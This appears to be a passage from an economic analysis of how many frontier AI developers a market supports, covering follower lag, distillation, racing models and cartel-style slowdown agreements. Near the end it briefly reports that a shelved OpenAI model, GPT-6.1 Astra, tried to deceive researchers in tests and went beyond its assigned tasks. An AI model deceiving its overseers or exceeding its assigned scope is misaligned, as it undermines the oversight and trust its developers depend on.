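
The savings would raise the number of developers a market can support from four to 4.2. In Sutton's model, developers would spend the savings on better AI models, and their number wouldn't change. Even a saving of a third is optimistic, because competition between neighbouring developers has pushed pay up.

Clustering matters more for whether a company can start. A founder who can't hire anyone who has trained a large model may be unable to enter at any affordable price. Anthropic's founders got that experience at OpenAI, so the Bay Area has probably added at least one company to the frontier. The area has also produced several companies that raised billions of dollars but never reached the frontier or soon left it.

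Clustering therefore seems to increase the number of attempts much more than the number of developers that last. It also keeps most of those attempts in the few places that already have a leading developer, because founders tend to stay where they have worked. If one of the Bay Area's leaders failed, its former staff could quickly join or start another company nearby. That company might then replace it at the frontier, leaving the number of frontier developers unchanged.

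## Whether followers catch up or leaders pull away

Goldstein and Salib expect followers to stay close enough to limit what the leaders can charge. Korinek and Vipra worry that a leader whose models do AI research will eventually leave the followers behind.

### How the cost of catching up falls

Diminishing returns to training compute help followers. Under the scaling law used earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has only about 12% more error. The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance also falls as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give two examples in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance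 for a tenth of the price. Both examples imply that the cost halves every six or seven months, slightly faster than the eight months Goldstein and Salib use.

At eight months per halving, a follower with 1/R of the compute that a leader used can match the leader's model after

8 × log₂R months.

By then the leader has moved on. Suppose leaders and followers all quadruple their compute every year, as Epoch AI assumed for the top two developers. Compute then doubles every 6 months and efficiency every 8, so the two multiplied together double every 3.4 months. The follower's lag behind the moving leader settles at

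3.4 × log₂R months.

| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Wait to match a fixed model, on a fixed budget | Lag behind a moving leader, if both quadruple compute yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 months | 3 months |
| 1/3 | 13 months | 5 months |
| 1/10 | 27 months | 11 months |
| 1/100 | 53 months | 23 months |

The lags in the last column are shorter because the follower's budget is growing too. A follower whose compute stopped growing would fall further behind every month.

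Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to the table, a gap that large implies a lag of at least 11 months for either MiniMax or Zhipu. Most measurements in 2026 put the best followers three to eight months behind, so followers must have other ways to save compute.

### What DeepSeek V3 cost

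In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, and reported that its final training run had taken 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether the leading developers needed so many chips.

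According to DeepSeek's technical report, the $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 10–23% of R&D compute at OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its R&D compute for V3 cost about $25–58 million, not including salaries.

V3 was efficient, but close to the existing trend. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for the original GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. That is 6.4 times less, and a halving every eight months predicts about 6 times less. V3 also scored somewhat higher than GPT-4, so it probably beat the trend slightly. It showed that a well-run follower could match an almost two-year-old model very cheaply, but not that a newcomer could lead for $5 million.

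### Copying, distillation and open weights

Followers can copy methods from papers, from released models and from the staff they hire. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several developers followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

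Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't spare them most of the research. Leaders can also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their models.

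Distillation helps followers more. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. (Strictly, distillation also uses the stronger model's internal probabilities.) Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. Far fewer can be enough, since DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the number DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

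How well distillation works depends on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, but less than ten times.

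That guess fits the lag formula quite well. A four-month lag means a 2.2-fold disadvantage in effective compute, and an eight-month lag means a fivefold one. To keep its lag in that range, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to use it 2 to 4.5 times as efficiently as the leader does.

A leader can reduce distillation by selling its best model only to selected customers, as Google did at first with Gemini 4 Carbon. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a leader, because it trains a model to imitate an existing one. A follower still has to build practice environments and run its own reinforcement learning to develop strong reasoning across many kinds of work.

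Open weights let a follower skip pre-training. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models started from Qwen weights that Alibaba had paid to train. But this depends on companies publishing their weights. Baidu began doing so after DeepSeek's success, while Meta has become less enthusiastic about it and Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag take the best open-weight model and count how many months earlier a closed model first did as well. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so people often use the same figures for China's lag.

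Epoch AI measured the lag between open and closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better, which gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher gave six months. The average gap in points was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore give a lag of anywhere from four to eight months, depending on how it is measured.

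The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them non-public. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched models only two months old.

*How far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a longer lag on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' index and gets one of the shortest lags. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates the lag for hacking skills, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of visual reasoning, in which models interpret photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

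| Measured by | Models and tests | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | Jan–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | Apr 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4–7 |
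| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | Sept 2026 | 7 |
| Barry | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, hacking | Oct 2026 | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, public benchmarks | undated | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, private benchmarks | undated | 8–10 |

Three of the rows cover the same model in the same month, yet their estimates of the lag range from 3.4 to 7 months. The choice of test accounts for much of the variation. Developers can tune a model to benchmarks they have seen, and followers seem to do this more than leaders. The private tests are therefore probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, and they suggest a lag of more than half a year.

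Differences between models also look smaller on easy tests. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's overall ratings put the two models 460 points apart. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times V4's. At that ratio, V4 would solve about 88% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, but only about 41% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time.

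For the same reason, percentage gaps in scores are a poor substitute for gaps measured in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap averaged 10–15% over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The followers have surely improved, but a percentage gap also shrinks when the leaders approach full marks.

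Two assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave very different results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 in Arena's test of building web pages and other interfaces. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 trailed the strongest American models in cyberattacks. Across 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code they like, while the American models achieved it in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

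The trend over time is unclear. Epoch AI's average gap was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Neither change is large compared with the differences between methods.

### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months may cover most of the period when a model earns the most. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked model versions on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. The typical frontier version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and three quarters within 20. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. A follower that takes four months to match a frontier version therefore arrives after that version has typically lost well over half of its share.

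Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses value much more slowly, at about 40–50% a year. A leader that keeps releasing models can therefore stay ahead even though each one sells well only briefly. Their data come from customers who can switch models by changing a line of code, so customers elsewhere probably stay with a model longer.

The decline also varies by task. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play. In translation it didn't decline, possibly because older models already translate well enough for most customers.

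### Why efficiency also helps leaders

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

p = f(i),

where i is the money a developer invests in compute and f is the efficiency with which the industry turns that money into performance. When f improves, a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. They call this the access effect. The same improvement lets every developer get more from its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. If a leader invests $1 billion and a follower $100 million, better methods raise both models and the leader's stays ahead. The leader is also first to reach any new capability, and until the next improvements arrive it may have no competitors at all.

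As in Sutton's model, a fall in costs for everybody doesn't necessarily add developers at the frontier. The gap between leaders and followers could even grow, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and don't share all their methods.

Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps there and smaller developers catch up. Translation may be nearing that point. Pilz and colleagues expect the opposite where customers use AI to beat one another, as in financial trading or lawsuits, because a slightly better model can then be worth a lot more, however good both models are.

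The leaders' compute also helps them find efficiencies. Epoch AI points out that developers need many experiments to learn which methods still work at large scale, and that some methods, including the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Scarcity pushes followers to take risks a leader might avoid, and DeepSeek has devised several important ways to save memory and compute. But OpenAI and Google developed most of the biggest advances, including transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models.

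### Unreleased models and chip controls

All of these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. If leaders finish their models three months before selling them, a measured lag of four months is really seven. OpenAI's internal chart from November also suggests a sizeable unreleased lead. Followers may hold models back too, but they have more reason to release quickly because they are trying to win customers from the leaders. The real gap is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

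Chinese developers may also find it harder to get chips. American export controls limit what they can buy, so they have rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

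Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model came as close to the leaders as before. If a developer releases every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, compared with six months if it releases yearly. Losing compute would increase the lag more. By the lag formula, if a follower's compute stayed flat for a year while the leaders' quadrupled, its lag would grow by about seven months.

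How well the rule works will depend on enforcement, smuggling and how quickly China can make its own chips. In April 2026, before the rule, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was much less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap may be widening.

### When better models speed up research

So far the leader's advantage has come from money. If models do much of the research, a better model is an advantage in itself. Let A be the capability of a developer's best model, and let k stand for the compute and staff it devotes to research. A simple model of its progress is

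growth rate of A = k × Aˢ⁻ᵈ.

Each doubling of A makes research 2ˢ times as productive but the next improvement 2ᵈ times as hard to find. Suppose two developers have the same k, and the leader's model is twice as capable as the follower's. If the follower grows at 50% a year, the leader grows faster than that when s is greater than d, and more slowly when s is less than d.

| s − d | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Ratio between them |
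|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 71% | 50% | widens |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | stays at 2 |
| −0.5 | 35% | 50% | narrows |

Chips are one guide to how large d can be. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over 20 to 25 doublings, that is roughly 12–16% more researchers for each doubling. If AI research got harder at the same rate, a lead would grow whenever doubling a model's capability made research more than about 16% more productive. But AI research may well get harder much faster.

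The follower's lag in months stays the same in all three rows of the table because, with equal resources and no copying, it reaches the same levels as the leader, just later. If s exceeds d, that lag covers more and more progress, so a follower that is always six months behind could end up selling a far inferior product.

Unequal resources do change the lag. A developer with a tenth of the leader's k needs ten times as long to make the same progress. If it relied only on its own research, it would fall another nine years behind for each year of the leader's progress it reproduced. Chinese followers have stayed within months of the leaders despite compute gaps of this size, which is good evidence that they benefit from copying.

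Copying may not be enough if research accelerates. Suppose it adds 30 percentage points to the follower's growth. In the first row the follower then grows at 80% and gains on the leader. Once both models are ten times as capable, the leader grows at 224% and the follower at 188%, so the gap widens again. (This assumes that copying doesn't speed up too. It might, if the follower's own models got better at reconstructing the leader's methods.)

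### How far the loop has closed

Leading developers intend to use AI to speed up AI development. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei described how Anthropic would build models that were good at coding and AI research and use them to produce the next generation faster. He said the question was how fast that loop would close.

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing complex inference code.

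The unfinished tasks limit the effect on research as a whole. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go

1/(1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9

times as fast, compared with 1.3 times at March's rate. Even this is optimistic, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep those that agents do badly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* makes the related point that hard-to-automate tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

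More agent work doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In an earlier report, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so it's hard to tell how much the agents contributed. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene at least once.

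This loop needs compute both to run the agents and to run the experiments they propose. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used agents most each used more than $7,000 worth a day at list prices. Giving 100 researchers that much for 250 working days would cost $175 million, more than half of Zhipu's total spending in the first six months of 2025. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, which adds to its advantage over a follower that has to rent them.

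Epoch AI judged in April that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. OpenAI's doubled success rate is some evidence of that change, but no developer has shown signs of pulling away so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still replaced each other at the top of public rankings during the autumn.

### What lag data would decide between the views

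The most useful record would date each model from the end of its training instead of its release, and score it on private tests that are still hard for the leaders. It would report the gap in capability as well as in months, because a research feedback loop can widen the capability gap without changing the lag in months. It would also include each developer's compute, to separate the effect of a better research model from the effect of more compute.

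If one or two developers pull away, the gap between first and third place should widen among internal models before public ones, and faster than differences in compute would explain. If a small group lasts, companies with much less compute should stay a steady distance behind it. If many developers can coexist, followers' lag on private tests should stay short even as the leaders' compute advantage grows.

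Two recent changes offer natural tests of how followers keep up with leaders. The rule on remote access should slow Chinese developers but not similar-sized developers in Europe or the United States, so comparing their progress during 2027 would show how much compute matters. Leaders have also begun to restrict access to some of their strongest models. If followers take longer to match those models than ones anybody could query, distillation has been a major reason they have kept up.

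## How the number of developers affects racing

A developer that expects rivals to match its model within months may cut its testing short or release the model with known faults, which is known as racing. In most formal models, more developers means more racing, but in several of them the gap between developers and the value of winning matter at least as much as the number of developers.

### Racing to the precipice

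Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − s.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

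μ determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. At μ = 10 it is worth a tenth of that.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. The cut costs it ε/n, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning and would now win with a less safe AI. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives

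s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make everyone less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by being reckless.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

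| Teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. In the top row, with μ = 10, disaster is impossible until there are more than ten teams. In the middle row, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. With two teams, only those with a capability below 2 take risks, and there is a 4% chance that both are below 2. With five, teams below 5 take risks, but the chance that all five are below 5 is 3%, and the winner in that case is more careful on average than the winner of two teams below 2.

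The number of teams affects the bottom row only by changing the leader's average advantage over the second team. That advantage shrinks as the number of teams grows, and with five teams it is half what it is with two.

The model also describes a race with a single end point and no customers, whereas frontier developers overtake each other and keep selling models while they are behind.

### Leaders, followers and ties

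*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding when to deploy a dangerous technology. A state that waits learns to use the technology more safely, but its rival may win in the meantime. Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate, or that state has little chance of winning, it waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If it is capable and dreads losing, it deploys technology it barely understands, and the danger falls if it catches up.

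In one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster 11% of the time, compared with 1% if it deploys a version one step less powerful. A follower that catches up can therefore deploy the same capability as before at a 1% risk instead of 11%. With three states and intermediate enmity, two leaders and one follower can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader.

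This model is about states seeking a decisive military or political advantage, so it applies only loosely to companies. It still suggests watching developers that are slightly behind and running out of money, since they may have the most to gain from a gamble.

In theory, even two firms may or may not race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that safety research advances steadily and that the danger depends on how far the best AI model is ahead of it. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. The follower keeps racing while it is behind, since only the leader's model creates danger.

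A monopoly wouldn't remove the danger either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two rivals who can see each other's decisions push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But the monopolist still keeps going until the extra profit no longer makes up for the extra risk of disaster.

### Separating count, closeness and the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the number of labs from the size of the prize and the value of a head start. Suppose N equal labs are developing AI, and a month's delay by all of them would reduce the accumulated danger by V. If one lab delays alone, the danger falls by only V/N. The lab loses r, the cost of receiving its profits a month later. It also loses κπ(N − 1)/N through worse odds of winning the prize, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much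 a month's head start improves the odds. It accepts the delay only if V/N is at least as large as both losses together, which means

V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1).

If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay whenever V ≥ r, because a common delay leaves each lab's odds unchanged. In Gan's main case there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 7.5% and π is one half. Deciding separately, the labs then refuse any delay that reduces the danger by less than 8.25% a month, which is 33 times the joint threshold.

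| Change to the main case | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None (three labs) | 50% | 75% |
| One lab fewer | 11% | 53% |
| One lab more | 95% | 81% |
| Head start half as valuable | 8% | 49% |
| Head start twice as valuable | 95% | 81% |
| Prize a quarter of industry value instead of half | 8% | 49% |

Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The levels are therefore assumptions, and comparing rows is more useful. Halving the value of a head start reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs.

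Gan also assumes that an extra lab adds no danger if all labs keep to the same speed. If each lab does add danger, having more labs can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

In Gan's model, all labs are level, but the contest formula can also be used to calculate how the gap between labs affects the incentive to race. In a race between two labs, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by κ × p × (1 − p), where p is its current chance. The gain is 1.9 percentage points when the labs are level, 1.8 when they are six months apart and 0.9 when they are two years apart. By this formula, followers' usual lag of three to eight months does little to weaken the incentive.

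An extra developer can also affect the resources available to the others. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough for both safety and speed.

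### Patent races

Economists studied races between firms long before there were frontier AI developers. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for its research up front. The time of discovery is random, but firms that spend more make the discovery sooner on average. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption by having firms pay as they go until one of them wins.

To see the difference, let n firms compete for a prize V, let research at speed h cost h²/2, and ignore discounting. Each firm's best speed is then

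√(V(n − 1))/n if it pays up front, and
V(n − 1)/(n − ½) if it pays as it goes.

When the number of firms rises from two to five, each firm slows down by 20% in the first case and speeds up by 33% in the second. The time to the first discovery falls in both cases, to 50% of what it was in the first and 30% in the second.

Frontier developers commit to some research spending in advance and can adjust the rest. Their long leases on data centres resemble the payments in Loury's model, while their budgets for experiments can change from month to month. It's therefore unclear whether another rival would make any one developer hurry, but some developer would probably reach each new capability sooner. That would leave less time for safety research, even if no developer became less careful.

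Competition may speed up research only up to a point. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues studied 311 British firms from 1973 to 1994, measuring innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose as competition increased, then fell when competition became intense. They argued that firms with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, while a firm far behind has little reason to catch up if fierce competition has already eliminated the profits. Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship in American data in 2013, so this pattern may not hold everywhere. Both studies measured competition by profit margins, and neither looked at safety.

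### Inspection stations and airlines

In many places, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers want to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty car falls on other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

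That pattern alone could have other causes, such as garages opening where cars are newer. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, studied vehicle inspections in Chile and found that misreporting began as soon as a market had any competition. They followed the same vehicles and stations over time as new stations opened. On average, a new competitor raised the chance that a car passed at an existing station by nearly ten percentage points. Giving each market to a single operator reduced approvals and emissions without making the service worse.

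The Chilean result is good evidence that competition can reduce safety when customers want leniency and others bear the harm. An AI developer faces similar pressure when customers want a model that refuses fewer requests, including dangerous ones. But drivers care mostly about passing the inspection, whereas AI customers also want a capable and reliable product. A fourth AI developer may therefore increase racing less than a second inspection station increases misconduct.

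Airlines are a closer match on reliability, since passengers suffer directly in a crash. Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. Devra Golbe found no clear link between profitability and safety in 1986, and American accident rates kept falling after deregulation increased competition in 1978, though the government continued to inspect airlines and certify their aircraft. Rose's result suggests that competition is most dangerous when it leaves a company short of money. An AI developer can be short of money even in a market with only two or three rivals.

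### Cases of haste and restraint

In 2022 Anthropic trained an early version of Claude but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March. There were only a few serious competitors then, but OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT was enough to hurry the others.

In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow looser requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's precautions now openly depend on its least careful rival, so each additional developer adds another chance that someone lowers the standard.

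OpenAI's decisions in late 2026 are mixed evidence about racing. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

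OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The overview also said that OpenAI had greatly strengthened its protections. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the first release to businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities, and that the company claimed the model surpassed Anthropic's best.

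The next decision is stronger evidence of restraint. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but that in tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

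OpenAI's rivals were very close at the time (Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra two days later), and its revenue was reportedly flat that autumn. A simple race model predicts that a developer in this position would release its AI model anyway.

The decision set OpenAI back less than it might seem, though, because the company had released three other models in September and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A developer can also still learn from a shelved model or use it internally. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve the model too, since customers would probably have disliked one that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. Another developer with the same test results could have chosen differently.

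Rivals didn't visibly slow down in response. Google and Anthropic both released stronger models by the end of November, although these were probably far along in development before September. Models of racing differ on how much rivals would respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's main case, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

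*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also delay a release, because firms may wait for rivals to try a technology first and learn from their mistakes. A first-mover advantage encourages firms to rush instead, and a rush is more likely when their technologies are similar. Frontier models are fairly similar, so a rush is more likely than a wait.

### Whether safety wins customers

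A reputation for safety can attract customers, so competition might reward careful developers. The Civitas Institute argues that this works only if customers understand the risks of each product, which disclosure laws and research on models' behaviour are making easier. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, is less sure whether the market will favour safety, because developers' business strategies can raise or lower customers' demand for it.

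Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the careful developer, is the obvious example. But programmers also liked Claude because it was good at coding, so Anthropic's lead in revenue doesn't measure how much its reputation was worth.

The argument works best for harms that customers suffer and can notice quickly, such as an agent deleting files or leaking a company's data. A bank can test for these before it signs a contract, and if there are several developers, it can leave a careless one. In that respect, more competition probably makes models safer. Competition does much less to prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon or attack another organization's network. As in emissions testing, the victims aren't the customers, and some customers would prefer the less restricted model.

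Damage to a developer's reputation may also come too late to make it more careful. Boeing and Airbus were the only two makers of large airliners, and both had strong reputations to protect. In 2011 Airbus was winning large orders for a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded with the 737 MAX instead of designing a new aircraft. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the grounding that followed cost Boeing about $20 billion. Boeing could fix the aircraft and win back some of its customers after the crashes, but an AI developer can't correct its mistakes in the same way if its first serious failure is a catastrophe.

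## How the number of developers affects agreements to slow down

Developers that race mainly because they expect their rivals to race could agree to slow down together. Most of what economists know about agreements between competitors comes from studying collusion, in which firms promise each other to keep prices high or output low. A safety agreement has a different purpose, which is to reduce a danger that its members share with everyone else. Its legal position is also less clear than that of price-fixing, which is a crime in the United States. And it is harder to monitor, because cartel members can check each other's prices by asking customers, while a developer can't easily tell what a rival is training. The theory of collusion is still useful, because in both cases each member may gain by breaking the promise while the others keep it.

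### How patient the members must be

Suppose N equal firms sell identical products and agree on the price that gives them the largest joint profit, π per period. Each earns π/N. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns about π, but only for one period, because the others then compete as hard as they can for ever and nobody makes a profit again. With δ again as today's value of a dollar earned next period, keeping the promise is worth

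π/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(N(1 − δ)),

and breaking it is worth π. Keeping it therefore pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

For an agreement between two firms to hold, each must value next period's profit at no less than a fraction δ = 0.5 of this period's. The minimum δ rises to 0.67 for three firms and 0.8 for five, because each firm has a smaller share of the profit to lose by breaking the agreement and a larger share to gain. If a period is a year and firms discount future profit by 10%, their δ is 0.9, which is enough for an agreement among ten.

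The condition gets much stricter if firms can hide a breach. If rivals take L years to notice one, the cheat earns π for all that time, and the condition becomes

δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

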